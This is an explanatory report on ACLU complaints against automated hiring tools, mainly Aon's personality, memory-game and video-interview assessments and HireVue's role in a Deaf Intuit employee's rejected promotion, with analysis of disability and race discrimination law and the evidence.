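# ACLU complaints against AI hiring tools: Aon's assessments and HireVue's automated interviews

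## What does the ACLU object to in automated hiring, and which laws does it use?

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) is a US non-profit organisation that litigates and lobbies on civil rights. Since 2023 it has brought complaints to federal and state agencies about automated hiring tests: online personality questionnaires, memory games and recorded video interviews that software administers and often scores. Employers usually buy these products from outside vendors and use them to thin out a pool of applicants before anyone reads a résumé. The ACLU and its partners have made four main filings:

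- Late 2023: the ACLU and the law firm Winston Cooks filed class-wide charges with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for job discrimination, against the vendor Aon and an employer that used its tests, on behalf of a biracial autistic applicant, as the ACLU (2024) later announced.
- May 30, 2024: the ACLU asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, to investigate Aon, in its *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief*.
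- March 2025: the ACLU, its Colorado affiliate and two partners complained to the Colorado Civil Rights Division about the software company Intuit and the interview vendor HireVue, on behalf of a Deaf employee whom Intuit had refused a promotion, according to Public Justice's *Complaint Filed Against Intuit and HireVue Over Biased AI Hiring Technology* (2025).
- October 6, 2026: the ACLU (2026) and its Northern California affiliate asked the California Civil Rights Department to investigate the vendor Criteria Corporation, chiefly over a test of "emotional intelligence".

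These are all complaints to government agencies, not lawsuits. An EEOC charge is a formal accusation that a worker normally has to file before suing in federal court. *AI screening systems face fresh scrutiny*, from the employer-side law firm Fisher Phillips, explains that the agency investigates and may try to broker a settlement, and that the worker has 90 days to sue after receiving a right-to-sue letter. The California complaint asks a state agency to investigate. The FTC complaint asks for an investigation and for orders that would stop Aon from making deceptive claims and pause the sale of its tests.

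### The general case against the tests

The ACLU's first objection is that many tests score loosely defined traits, such as optimism, extroversion or the ability to handle pressure, that few jobs clearly require. Moore (2023), director of the ACLU's Racial Justice Program, raised this with the EEOC in *Navigating Employment Discrimination in AI and Automated Systems*. Autism, depression or attention deficit disorder can lower a person's score on these traits, so the score becomes a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for something the employer may not lawfully select on. Postcodes, names and colleges can similarly act as proxies for race, even when the developer has removed race from the data. One résumé-screening company found that its model used being named Jared and having played high school lacrosse as predictors of a successful employee.

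The lacrosse example shows what can happen when a program searches past hiring data for correlations. It is hardly relevant to a questionnaire whose designers chose the traits in advance. To challenge such a questionnaire, the ACLU needs evidence that people with a given disability score lower, and that they lose jobs they could do because of those scores.

A second objection is that applicants seldom learn what a test measures. An autistic applicant who does not know that a questionnaire scores emotional awareness has no reason to ask for an alternative. Akselrod and Venzke, writing for the ACLU in August 2023, made this point about AI hiring tools in general, and the FTC complaint gives Aon's guide for test-takers as an example. The guide promised "no possibility of bias", and its later passage on disability dealt with physical barriers such as visual or motor impairment. Applicants who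 ask for a change must also disclose a disability to a stranger who is deciding whether to hire them, and the ACLU points out that those unwilling to do so can only withdraw.

The ACLU also objects to the scale of automated hiring, because a flawed test can affect applicants at every firm that buys it, not only those at one firm, as a prejudiced manager would. Aon says it administers more than 30 million assessments a year across 90 countries, and its marketing features a client that used its assessment to screen out 62% of applicants. The ACLU concludes that Aon's products can affect a significant share of the US labour force. That may be true, but the 30 million figure is worldwide and does not show how many US employers reject people on a score alone. The ACLU's wider statistics need similar care. Moore told the EEOC that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use automated decision tools in hiring,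 but the underlying study counted applicant tracking systems, a broad class of software that stores and sorts applications. Only some of these systems rank or reject applicants.

Finally, outsiders can rarely check the tools because vendors and employers hold the records of who took a test, how they scored and who advanced. Gerchick and Akselrod (2024), in *The Critical Role of Research in the Fight for Algorithmic Accountability*, add that independent researchers have studied big platforms such as LinkedIn and Facebook but have done little research on the hundreds of smaller products employers use to evaluate applicants. The ACLU's evidence on Aon came largely from technical manuals it found on Aon's Norwegian support site. According to the ACLU, Aon disabled the link to them sometime after the EEOC charges, and the ACLU knows of no other public source for the manuals.

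### What the ACLU wants changed

The ACLU wants vendors to involve disabled people in designing their products, audit those products thoroughly for discrimination, and market them honestly. It has also asked the FTC to make Aon disclose the risks of its tests, stop selling them for employment decisions until it removes the discrimination, and withdraw any test it cannot fix.

The ACLU believes employers should stop using tools that carry a high risk of screening people out by disability, race or sex. For the tools they keep, Akselrod and Venzke call for a robust third-party assessment, notice to applicants, and accommodations. Mimbela and Akselrod, also of the ACLU, want employers to use their buying power by refusing products that vendors will not open to scrutiny.

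Akselrod and Venzke ask the EEOC to set standards for impact assessments and notice, and to bring enforcement actions. The bills they describe to legislators would make employers disclose when AI has influenced a decision and what data it used, require assessments before a tool is used, or add new duties not to discriminate. Some state bills would ban the riskiest uses. In October 2026, Santiago (2026) reported on a planned statewide ban in *California moves to bar AI emotion-reading tools at work*.

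### The reply that people are biased too

Vendors and the industrial psychologists who build their tests compare the tests with what employers would otherwise use. An employer who drops a test usually goes back to résumés and unstructured interviews, where candidates get different questions and a first impression can decide the outcome. Aon argues in its marketing that people "bring our biases to the table", whereas a test sets everyone the same task and scores it in the same way. A standardised test also produces scores that its designer can use to compare groups, drop a question, move the pass mark and measure again, which nobody can do with a manager's hunch. Aon says its assessments are "regularly retested" and cites a case in which candidates who reported disabilities passed at a similar rate to those who did not. HireVue told HR Dive that its psychologists and data scientists continuously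 conduct research on race, ability and other protected statuses.

The claim also has support from outside the companies that sell these tools. In *Testimony of Pauline Kim*, Kim told the EEOC that predictive hiring tools could remove some forms of human bias, and Moore relies on Kim's legal scholarship for several of her warnings about the same tools.

Moore accepts that human hiring is biased but disputes that software does better. Her testimony cites a 2022 study in which researchers sent more than 80,000 fictitious applications to large employers. Applicants with traditionally Black names were less likely to advance than otherwise similar applicants with traditionally white names. Controlled comparisons of software and human screeners are scarce, she told the EEOC, and one by the research group Learning Collider found that a typical AI-driven tool selected 50% fewer Black applicants than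 human screeners did. That result comes from a single study of screening software and provides little evidence about personality questionnaires or memory games.

An ACLU commentary adds that tools trained on workers whom managers already favoured are merely "laundering" human bias through software. This criticism applies more to products that learn from an employer's own staff than to Aon's, since Aon describes the model behind its video interviews as "client-independent". The case against Aon therefore has to rest mainly on the traits it chose to measure and on errors in the technology.

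The ACLU makes a stronger argument when it asks who checks these tools. LinkedIn disclosed in 2018 that its recruiting tool had unfairly ranked men above women, and it says it has taken steps to fix the problem. Moore takes this to show that workers had depended entirely on the company to find and admit the fault, though a vendor could cite it as proof that software can be corrected. Corrections can also fall short. Facebook agreed in 2019 to remove protected characteristics and close proxies from its job ad targeting tools, but its algorithm kept picking up more distant proxies.

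The ACLU answers the claim that automation is inherently neutral better than the claim that it improves on earlier hiring methods, because its FTC complaint does not compare Aon's tests with the interviews they replace. This omission matters less for the legal claims. Aon advertised "no adverse impact", and being less biased than an interviewer would not make that statement true. An employer also cannot justify a discriminatory test simply by showing that its managers discriminate more.

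### The laws on discrimination

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids job discrimination by race, sex and certain other characteristics. It covers adverse impact (also called disparate impact), where a practice that looks neutral passes one group at a markedly lower rate, whatever the employer intended. The founding case is *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Before Title VII, the company's North Carolina plant confined Black workers to its lowest-paid department. After the law came in, the company dropped that rule but required workers to pass two general knowledge tests for a job in any other department, which in effect blocked every Black worker from transferring. The EEOC found that the tests had nothing to do with the jobs, and the Supreme Court held them unlawful.

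The four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US guidelines, treats a group's pass rate below 80% of the highest group's as a sign of adverse impact. If 60 of 100 white applicants and 40 of 100 Black applicants pass a test, the ratio is 40/60, or 67%, which is below the threshold. If the employer then lowers the pass mark so that 90 white and 78 Black applicants pass, the ratio rises to 87%, above the threshold, even though the test and the gap in average scores have not changed. A difference in average scores is therefore a warning of adverse impact, but proving it requires the pass rates at a particular employer.

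Once a worker has shown adverse impact, the employer can defend the test as job-related and consistent with business necessity, usually with a study showing that people who score higher do that job better. The worker can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative, and the quality of human interviews becomes relevant at this stage. The ACLU (2023) welcomed a May 2023 EEOC document confirming that Title VII applies to algorithmic hiring tools.

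The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) has three rules that matter for these tests.

- Screen-out occurs when a disability lowers someone's performance on a selection criterion and the person loses a job opportunity as a result. Take a driver with depression who scores low on a "positivity" scale and hears no more from the employer. The driver can complain without statistics on other applicants. To defend the test, the employer must show that it is job-related and necessary, and that no reasonable accommodation would have let the driver meet the standard.
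- Reasonable accommodation is a change to the hiring process or the job that gives a disabled person an equal chance. If a Deaf candidate asks for live captions in a video interview, the employer must provide them or an effective substitute, unless doing so would cause undue hardship.
- A disability-related inquiry is a question likely to reveal a disability, and employers may not ask one before making a conditional job offer. The ACLU's plainest example is Criteria's test, which asks candidates to match facial expressions to emotions, much as clinical tests for autism do.

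The ACLU argues that Aon's personality test also breaks the inquiry rule. This is harder to argue than it would be for a direct question about medication, because a low score on a trait may be associated with a diagnosis without revealing one. In addition to these federal rules, the California complaint relies on the state's Fair Employment and Housing Act, and the Colorado complaint relies on the Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act.

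### Reaching the vendor

Title VII and the ADA regulate employers, employment agencies and unions. A company that sells a test to an employer does not appear to be any of these, so a rejected applicant who wants to bring a claim against the vendor under either law needs a legal argument that the law covers it.

Under one theory, the vendor is the employer's agent. This works best where the employer has handed over part of the hiring decision, for instance by letting the vendor's software reject applicants without a recruiter ever seeing them. It is weaker where the vendor only reports a score and a manager decides. Under a second theory, the vendor is an employment agency, a business that regularly finds workers for employers or jobs for workers. A recruiting platform might qualify, but a firm that only tests people who have already applied is a poor fit. Under the third, the vendor is an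 indirect employer because it controlled access to the job and used that control to discriminate, even though it would never have employed the applicant itself. Mimbela and Akselrod note that the EEOC has argued in a federal case that employment discrimination law can apply to vendors.

Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce. It applies to a vendor's own advertising and sales, no matter who makes the hiring decision.

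An advertisement is deceptive if it conveys something false or misleading that is material, meaning likely to affect the customer's choice. For example, a vendor would clearly be deceiving customers if it advertised "no adverse impact" while its product failed Black applicants at twice the rate of white ones. Vague praise, which lawyers call puffery, does not count as deception. The ACLU argues that Aon's claims are not puffery because they can be measured. This argument is more convincing for "no adverse impact" than for "fair".

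An unfair practice need not involve a false statement, but it must cause, or be likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. For example, losing a job because of a discriminatory test is a substantial injury, and applicants cannot reasonably avoid it when they have no say in which test the employer uses. The ACLU argues that the discrimination brings no benefit, because Aon could sell tests without the discriminatory effect.

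Both claims depend on someone being a "consumer". Employers qualify fairly easily because they buy the product. For workers, the ACLU cites earlier FTC orders, including one against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, that defined consumers to include employees and job applicants.

Only the FTC can enforce Section 5, so neither the ACLU nor a rejected applicant can sue Aon under it. The agency also does not have to answer the complaint.

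## Do Aon's tests disadvantage disabled and non-white applicants?

The deception claim depends on comparing Aon's advertising with the results of its tests. When the ACLU collected the advertising in May 2024, Aon promised "no adverse impact" on several product pages. It described valid assessments as "bias-free" on another page, and said on a third that assessment tools "automatically lead to a more diverse hiring or development process". Aon made its strongest claim about its personality test, ADEPT-15, which it said it had "developed from the ground up" to show minimal differences by ethnicity, culture, gender and disability status. Aon's *Pre-Hire Talent Assessment* reports a 3.3% increase in minority applicants and a 5.2% increase in female applicants at the defence firm BAE Systems. Those figures count applicants, so they don't show whether the tests have an adverse impact, which depends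 on who passes.

Aon's guide for test-takers, *All You Need to Know about Taking Part in an Online Assessment* (marked 2019), promises "no possibility of bias" because no supervisor is present. A computer can remove an examiner's favouritism, but the questions may still put some people at a disadvantage. The guide's reference to disability is slightly broader than the ACLU suggests, because the ACLU quotes "visual or motor impairment" but leaves out the next words, "or any other disability". Still, the only help the guide mentions is technical aids, equipment and computer settings, which don't change which traits a test measures.

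### ADEPT-15

ADEPT-15 scores applicants on 15 traits, such as "Drive", "Positivity" and "Awareness". It takes about 25 minutes, and Aon's *Adept-15* page claims it has been given over 8 million times. The applicant sees two statements at a time, chooses the one they agree with more, and marks how strongly they agree. A pair might be "I work well with other people" and "People who know me best say I am level-headed". The applicant cannot choose both, reject both or skip the question. Aon generally pairs statements that sound equally desirable, so that applicants cannot pick the more flattering one.

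The test is also adaptive. As the applicant answers, an algorithm estimates their level on each trait and uses the estimates to choose the next pair of statements. Someone whose early answers suggest low "Liveliness" will see more statements aimed at people low on that trait. Aon has more than 1,000 statements, which it can combine into hundreds of thousands of pairs. The employer can receive scores on all 15 traits or a chosen few, an overall score for fit with the job, and suggested interview questions.

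The ACLU argues that several of these traits overlap with autism, depression or anxiety. "Positivity", for example, measures how happy, optimistic and resilient someone is, and "Liveliness" measures how outgoing and socially confident they are. *Advocates Say Workplace AI Vendors 'Ignore' Disability Bias* (Cullen, 2024) notes that the EEOC has warned that questions about optimism could screen out workers with depression.

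For autism, the ACLU compared ADEPT-15 statements with two questionnaires that clinicians use when assessing adults, the Autism Spectrum Quotient (AQ) and the Ritvo Autism Asperger Diagnostic Scale (RAADS-R):

| ADEPT-15 statement | Similar item in a clinical questionnaire |
|---|---|
| "I have difficulty determining how someone feels by looking at their face" | AQ: whether the person finds it easy to read thoughts or feelings from a face |
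| "I tend to avoid large groups of people" | RAADS-R: "I like to be by myself as much as I can" |
| "I do better when things are consistent and predictable" | AQ: "I prefer to do things the same way over and over again" |

The ACLU's client recalled the first two ADEPT-15 statements from memory, so Aon's exact wording may differ. The first is also the closest match in the ACLU's comparison. Even if the client remembered it perfectly, the overlap would show only that the test covers some of the same topics as the questionnaires. An autistic person's score also depends on the other statement in each pair. Someone who struggles to read faces may still not choose the statement about it if the other one describes them better.

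Research on personality scores gives the ACLU better evidence. Aon took ten of ADEPT-15's 15 traits from the five-factor model, which psychologists commonly use to describe personality in terms of neuroticism, extraversion, openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness. The ACLU cites a 2019 meta-analysis by Lodi-Smith and colleagues, which pooled earlier studies and found that autistic people tend to score higher on neuroticism and lower on the other four factors. On ADEPT-15, this would mean lower scores for "Positivity", "Composure", "Liveliness" and "Flexibility". Kotov and colleagues (2010) similarly linked depression and anxiety to high neuroticism and low conscientiousness. These findings make it likely that ADEPT-15 disadvantages people with these conditions, but they come from other questionnaires, and people may answer differently when a job is at stake.

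Aon gives employers reason to act on such scores. Its *ADEPT-15 Fact Sheet* says that top-scoring people are three times more likely to be top performers, and its interpretation guide advises employers to carefully consider scores at the far ends of the scale.

The ACLU also argues that the adaptive algorithm makes matters worse, because an autistic applicant with an unusual trait level will be shown more extreme statements and may get an extreme score. This argument is weak, because adaptive tests choose questions near a person's estimated level to measure it more precisely, and this does not by itself make the score more extreme.

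In 166 pages of technical documentation, the ACLU found only one step Aon took to check for disability bias, which was having outside lawyers review the statements. Aon's examples were statements that mentioned "seeing", "speaking" or "hearing", which it removed or reworded using words such as "noticing" or "communicating". The ACLU found no sign that Aon had asked clinical psychologists or autistic people to look for statements tied to autism or mental illness, a review that specialists in employment testing recommend. Aon may have done more than it wrote down, although it describes the manual as a detailed summary of its work. A legal review of wording could not show that disabled people score about the same as others.

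Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital rights group, told Cullen that vendors tend to neglect disability more than race, sex or age. He pointed to New York City's law on automated hiring tools, which requires bias audits for race and sex but not for disability. A vendor can pass such an audit and advertise its product as unbiased without checking it for disability bias.

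The manual also gives reason to doubt that ADEPT-15 measures traits consistently. To measure reliability, Aon gave the test to the same people twice, two weeks apart, and correlated their scores. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement. Aon advises employers on its blog not to buy a test with a reliability below 0.7, but 10 of the 15 traits fell below that level. The lowest was "Awareness", Aon's version of emotional intelligence, at 0.44. At that correlation, people who score at about the 16th percentile the first time will average around the 33rd two weeks later.

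Low reliability does not show bias against autistic people, because random error affects everyone and tends to hide differences between groups. It is still a problem for Aon, because an employer who rejects a disabled applicant over an "Awareness" score must show that the score is job-related, which is hard if the score changes so much in two weeks.

The case against ADEPT-15 mainly lacks direct evidence, since the complaint gives no scores or pass rates for autistic applicants or those with depression or anxiety. Aon's case study found that candidates who reported a disability passed at a similar rate to others. That doesn't settle the matter either, because the study groups all disabilities together and counts as disabled only people who chose to report a disability.

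In October 2024 the ACLU published model cards for the three tools. A model card is a short fact sheet, usually written by a system's developer, on how the system works and how the developer has tested it. The ACLU's *Model Card for gridChallenge Cognitive Assessment* (2024) lists several things as unknown, including whether Aon or any employer has tested for adverse impact by disability. By then the ADEPT-15 manual was no longer public, so the ACLU had to cite its own complaint instead, and it is hard for anyone else to check how the ACLU read the manual.

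### vidAssess-AI

vidAssess-AI is a recorded interview. According to Aon's *Talent Assessment Products and Tools*, employers can choose from over 600 questions or write their own, and candidates record their answers whenever they like. The ACLU pieced together the next steps from Aon's marketing, a patent application and a 2023 dissertation by Richard Justenhoven, one of the tool's developers.

1. IBM's Watson speech-to-text service turns the recording into a transcript.
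2. A version of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, sorts parts of the transcript by ADEPT-15 trait. It marks each as a positive or negative sign of the trait.
3. The software turns these marks into scores and sends the employer a report.

Suppose a candidate says, "I wasn't rattled when the client shouted at me." The model might tag this as a positive sign of "Composure". If the transcript reads "I was rattled", the answer could count against the candidate. The ACLU expects such errors to affect some groups more than others, because researchers have found that some transcription systems make more mistakes with Black speakers, non-native speakers and people with speech disabilities. It also cites research finding racial and disability bias in versions of BERT. But it does not know which version of IBM's system Aon used, and it has no transcripts from vidAssess-AI.

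The ACLU goes too far in saying that vidAssess-AI also "replicates" the discrimination in ADEPT-15. The two products score the same traits, but from very different material. An applicant who would admit on a questionnaire to having trouble reading faces may never mention it in an interview answer about a difficult customer. The interview could also disadvantage some autistic people more than the questionnaire does, for example if they answer questions very literally. Nobody outside Aon can tell how the two compare, because the company has not published a validity or adverse impact study for vidAssess-AI.

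In Aon's favour, the tool scores only words, not facial expressions or eye contact, and hiring managers can change the scores before they make a decision. A manager could correct an obvious transcription error, provided they watch the recording and don't simply accept the report.

### gridChallenge

gridChallenge is a short game that tests working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while doing something else. The screen briefly highlights a series of circles or arrows, and the player has to remember where they were and in what order. Before answering, the player does a distracting task, such as judging whether a pattern is symmetrical. There are nine rounds, and scores run from 0 to 100.

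Here the ACLU has direct evidence, because Aon published average scores by race. Aon reports the gaps as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by their pooled standard deviation. Compared with white test-takers, the averages were lower by:

- 0.48 for Black test-takers
- 0.38 for people of two or more ethnicities
- 0.37 for Hispanic or Latino test-takers
- 0.35 for Asian test-takers

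Aon treats a gap of 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large, but a gap's effect also depends on the pass mark. The table below shows the effect of a gap of 0.48 if both groups' scores follow a bell curve with the same spread.

| White candidates who pass | Black candidates who pass | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 79% | 0.88 |
| 80% | 64% | 0.80 |
| 50% | 32% | 0.63 |
| 20% | 9% | 0.47 |

An employer that uses gridChallenge only to remove the lowest scorers could keep the ratio of pass rates above the four-fifths threshold of 0.8. The ratio drops below 0.8 once fewer than about 80% of white candidates pass. Many employers are likely to be stricter than that, since they often buy these tests to shrink a large pool of applicants. The hotel chain Jurys Inn screened out 62% of applicants with a different Aon test. If white candidates passed gridChallenge at the corresponding rate of 38%,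 the ratio would be about 0.57.

These are calculations, not results from a real employer. An employer's applicants may differ from the people in Aon's study, and many employers combine several scores. Still, a gap of this size would have an adverse impact at a high pass mark, except in unusual circumstances.

The gaps on some of Aon's other cognitive tests are much larger. Black test-takers averaged 0.86 standard deviations below white test-takers on scales clues, a test of information processing, and 1.21 below in one study of switchChallenge, a test of deductive reasoning. With a gap of 1.21, about 11% of Black candidates would pass if half of white candidates did.

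In Aon's defence, gridChallenge has a smaller racial gap than many cognitive tests. Sackett and Ellingson (1997), whom the ACLU cites, said a Black-white gap of 1.0 was common on such tests. An employer that replaced an ordinary reasoning test with gridChallenge might well reject fewer Black applicants. Aon could have advertised that, which is very different from claiming "no adverse impact".

The evidence on disability is less direct. Several meta-analyses have found that autistic people score lower on average on working memory tests, and other studies have found the same for people with anxiety or depression. None of these studies used gridChallenge, and the ACLU has no gridChallenge scores for disabled people.

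A test with adverse impact can still be lawful if it is job-related, so it matters whether gridChallenge predicts job performance. Aon argues in its manual that working memory should predict job performance because it is the best predictor of general cognitive ability, which is in turn the best predictor of job performance. This does not necessarily follow, because a memory game can correlate fairly well with general ability and still be a poor predictor of performance in a particular job.

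Industrial psychologists also disagree about the second step. Employers can measure job performance only among the people they hire, who usually have higher test scores than those they reject. This narrower range of scores makes the test look less useful than it is, so researchers adjust their estimates upward. Sackett and colleagues (2022) argued that many of these adjustments were too large and had substantially inflated the apparent value of cognitive tests. Their work weakens the claim that such tests are the best single predictor of performance, but it does not show that the tests are useless.

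Aon also seems to lack direct evidence that gridChallenge scores predict job performance. The only studies in its manual that compare scores with job performance used GAME, the test it developed gridChallenge from, and Aon's research found meaningful differences between the two. The ACLU notes that Aon may have done other studies. If it hasn't, an employer would need its own evidence to defend rejecting people over a gridChallenge score.

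### The ACLU's argument to the FTC

The ACLU says Aon's advertising harms employers as well as applicants. Employers buy tests that do not work as advertised, and they lose qualified candidates and risk discrimination claims as a result. An employer is responsible for a discriminatory test even if it believed a vendor's assurance that the test was fair. Large companies can hire experts to examine a test, but the ACLU argues that smaller ones may take Aon at its word.

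The ACLU argues that Aon's assurances discourage applicants from asking for accommodations they have a right to. This is plausible, but the complaint gives no example of an applicant who read the candidate guide and decided not to ask. The guide also refers to EU law, so Aon may not have written it mainly for Americans.

The deception claim is strongest where Aon advertised "no adverse impact" while its own manuals reported racial gaps. Aon could correctly reply that a gap in average scores is not adverse impact until an employer sets a pass mark, but that also means Aon could not know its tests would have no adverse impact. The phrase appeared on pages selling packages of tests, such as those for drivers and trainees, so the FTC would need to establish which tests each package contained.

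Aon's claim that ADEPT-15 shows minimal differences by disability status is harder to prove false without scores from disabled people. The FTC may not have to prove it false, because the agency expects advertisers to have a reasonable basis for factual claims and could demand whatever data Aon had when it made this one.

The evidence gives the FTC more reason to ban Aon's deceptive claims than to pause sales, both of which the ACLU has requested. The racial gaps are enough to show that Aon's claim of "no adverse impact" needed at least a serious qualification. To justify halting sales of ADEPT-15 or vidAssess-AI, the FTC would want to see how disabled applicants score.

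### Aon's reply and its current marketing

Aon responded in an emailed statement to the news site Legal Dive that its tools are intended to be fair to everyone, that they follow industry best practices and EEOC, legal and professional guidelines, and that clients use them "in addition to other screenings and reviews". The statement did not address the racial gaps or the overlap with autism questionnaires.

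The point about other screenings matters only if they can make up for a low test score. Aon's own manual describes gridChallenge as suitable for screening out applicants before anyone reviews their résumés. In the *2025 Complaint against AON and MarketStar* (2025), a later lawsuit, an applicant alleges that the employer MarketStar used gridChallenge and ADEPT-15 this way and automatically rejected or downgraded low scorers.

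Aon has kept making similar claims since the ACLU complained. The candidate guide still promised "no possibility of bias" in July 2025. In November 2025, Aon's *Future-Proof Your Talent Acquisition* offered employers "fair and inclusive assessments free from adverse impact". In April 2026 the company was advertising "fair and unbiased assessments", and in July 2026 it said that vidAssess-AI "reduces bias". It was still selling ADEPT-15, and its product pages mentioned no changes to the tests and gave no results for disabled applicants.

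## Did an automated interview cost a deaf employee a promotion at Intuit?

The complaint against Intuit and HireVue concerns one worker's application for one job. Intuit makes the tax software TurboTax, and HireVue runs a platform on which candidates record answers to set questions. The worker, identified in the filings as D.K., is a Pawnee woman who is Deaf (the capital letter marks a cultural identity built around sign language). She uses American Sign Language and speaks English with a deaf accent. Her lawyers filed with both the Colorado Civil Rights Division and the EEOC. The history below comes from the ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* unless another source is named.

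### D.K.'s account

D.K. began seasonal work for Intuit in late 2019, helping TurboTax customers by phone. She asked for CART, live captions typed by a trained person, so that she could follow the calls. Intuit refused, so she read automatic captions and answered by voice. Customers rated her highly, but in her first year she scored low on one performance measure, which used software to check how closely employees followed their scripts. The software misinterpreted her accent and recorded mistakes she had not made. Her supervisors told her they could do nothing about the measure and moved her from phone calls to text chat. She still earned a bonus every year.

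In 2021 Intuit promoted D.K. to Tax Expert Lead, where she helped a team of about 400 tax associates with questions they could not answer. She joined the company's Accessibility Team in 2023 and warned its chair that HireVue interviews might exclude disabled applicants. The chair promised to look into it, but D.K. heard nothing more.

D.K.'s manager, who was on the hiring team, encouraged her to apply for the next job up, Seasonal Manager. She applied in spring 2024, and on June 21 Intuit invited her to a HireVue interview. The invitation gave an address for technical support but none for requesting accommodations. Having worked at the company for years, she knew whom to ask, and she requested CART. Intuit replied that she could turn on subtitles in HireVue's software.

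When she started the interview, she found no such option. She instead used Google Chrome's automatic captions, which made more mistakes, especially with complicated words. The interview had about a dozen video questions, mostly about management problems such as an employee who arrives late. Including the multiple-choice and essay questions, the session took her about three hours.

Intuit rejected D.K. on August 13. On September 25 she received an email advising her to give "more concise and direct answers", adapt her style to different audiences, project confidence and "practice active listening". The return address and generic wording led her to believe that HireVue's software had produced this advice.

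### How HireVue's automatic scoring works

The ACLU alleges that HireVue's software probably misread D.K.'s speech and gave her a lower score as a result. HireVue does sell automatically scored interviews, which work much like Aon's vidAssess-AI. According to HireVue's *2025 Explainability Statement* (2025), the process has three steps:

1. Rev.ai, an automatic speech recognition (ASR) service, turns the recorded answer into a transcript.
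2. A language model turns the transcript into a list of 768 numbers that represent its meaning. HireVue built this model from RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, and has a separate version for each of 19 competencies, such as communication and adaptability.
3. A statistical model uses those numbers to score the answer on a five-level scale from "novice" to "expert".

HireVue trained the last step to imitate about 60 trained raters, who scored recorded interviews, with two or three raters for each answer. Across 99,411 rated answers, the software's scores had an average correlation of 0.69 with the raters'. This average is weak evidence of how well the software scores deaf candidates, who were probably a small part of the sample. HireVue also removed answers with audio problems or too few words, which may have excluded some people with unusual speech.

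In its 2026 guide for employers, HireVue says the scoring ignores accent and dialect because it uses only text. But an accent can affect the score if it causes errors in the text.

Suppose a candidate says, "When the rules changed, I warned my team early. I handle change very easily," and the software transcribes this as, "When the rules changed, I want my team early. I had a chain very easily." The candidate described planning ahead and adapting, but neither is in the transcript. HireVue found that the phrase "handle change very easily" has a large effect on its adaptability score, so losing it could lower the candidate's score. *Automated Speech Recognition Bias in Personnel Selection* (Hickman, Langer and colleagues, 2025) raises the same concern about automatically scored interviews in general.

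Researchers measure these mistakes with the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. The invented transcript has four errors for 14 spoken words, a rate of 29%.

HireVue has some safeguards. Candidates can opt out of AI scoring, in which case a recruiter rates them on the same scale. If the software detects too little content in an answer, for example because the speech is unclear, it flags the answer for human review. HireVue acknowledges on a help page that a speech impediment can make the transcript less accurate, and says the candidate may get an "Insufficient Data Error" instead of a wrong score. This check could catch an answer that the software barely transcribes, but it might miss the example above, which is the right length and uses ordinary English words.

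### Did AI score D.K.'s interview?

HireVue's chief executive, Jeremy Friedman, told HR Dive that the complaint was based on "an inaccurate assumption" and that "Intuit did not use a HireVue AI-based assessment". Intuit called the allegations "entirely without merit" and said it provides reasonable accommodations to all candidates.

HireVue's denial is plausible because it sells recorded interviews both with and without AI scoring. Its customer help page, *What's the NYC hiring law?*, distinguishes employers who buy its assessments from those "only using Video Interviewing". HireVue also sells job simulations that it scores with fixed formulas instead of AI (HireVue, 2025).

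D.K.'s session was also unlike a typical AI-scored interview. HireVue says these have four to six video questions and two or three short games, and take 15 to 25 minutes in all. It also says candidates see a consent statement before AI scores them, but the ACLU mentions no such statement in the complaint. However, HireVue published these descriptions in 2025, and its practice may have been different in 2024.

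The ACLU writes in its complaint that the platform "can" generate scores and that AI "can be used" to transcribe answers, but it never explains how it knows that Intuit had these features switched on.

Its main evidence is the feedback email. The advice resembles HireVue's rating scale for communication, which rewards a concise message, attentive listening and adjusting to the audience. But HireVue gives the same scale to recruiters who rate candidates themselves, so a person could have written similar advice. Public Justice, the ACLU's partner, says in *D.K. v. Intuit/Hirevue* that the email came from Intuit.

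AI could also have processed the interview without scoring it. HireVue's Interview Insights transcribes interviews and summarises them for recruiters, but does not produce selection scores. Friedman appeared to rule this out as well by saying that "HireVue's AI was not used in this instance". Even if that is true, Intuit could have used another company's AI, or its own, to compare candidates or write the feedback.

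The companies could settle the question by producing the settings for this interview, any transcript or score report, and records of who or what wrote the email. If there was a score, the hiring team's notes and any pass mark would show whether it affected the decision. D.K. asked Intuit for her personnel file in October 2024, but had received very little of it by the time of the complaint. HireVue recommends that employers keep interview data for two years, which would have ended in summer 2026, but employers must normally keep records relevant to a pending charge, so the recording should still exist.

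### How well does software transcribe deaf speech?

If software did transcribe D.K.'s answers, it may have made many mistakes. Zhao, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Quantification of Automatic Speech Recognition System Performance*, tested services from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. They used 850 recordings from 24 deaf or hard-of-hearing people and nine hearing people. The ACLU cites this study when it says that software gets every other word wrong for deaf speakers. That is roughly the average, but the results varied greatly:

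| Speakers | Average word error rate |
|---|---|
| Hearing | 5.0% |
| All deaf and hard-of-hearing | 52.6% |
| Deaf and hard-of-hearing, highly intelligible | 9.5% |
| Deaf and hard-of-hearing, moderately intelligible | 46.6% |
| Deaf and hard-of-hearing, hard to understand | 85.9% |
| Deaf and hard-of-hearing, communicate by speech only | 19.7% |
| Deaf and hard-of-hearing, use both speech and sign | 51.5% |
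| Deaf and hard-of-hearing, communicate mainly by sign | 70.2% |

D.K.'s error rate could be far below the average of around 50% for deaf people who, like her, use both speech and sign. Her customers evidently understood her well on the phone, and the services did almost as well with highly intelligible deaf speakers as with hearing ones.

The trouble with Intuit's script software is the only direct evidence that speech recognition misheard D.K., and the ACLU gives no error rate for that software. The ACLU argues that Intuit should have known from this trouble that HireVue's software might mishear her too. The ACLU also suggests that the low score from 2020 may have counted against her in 2024. This seems unlikely, since Intuit promoted her in 2021 despite that score, but the performance data that the hiring team saw would show whether it did.

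Zhao and colleagues did not test Rev.ai, the service HireVue uses. HireVue reports an average error rate below 10% for Rev.ai in US English, but it gives no figure for deaf speakers.

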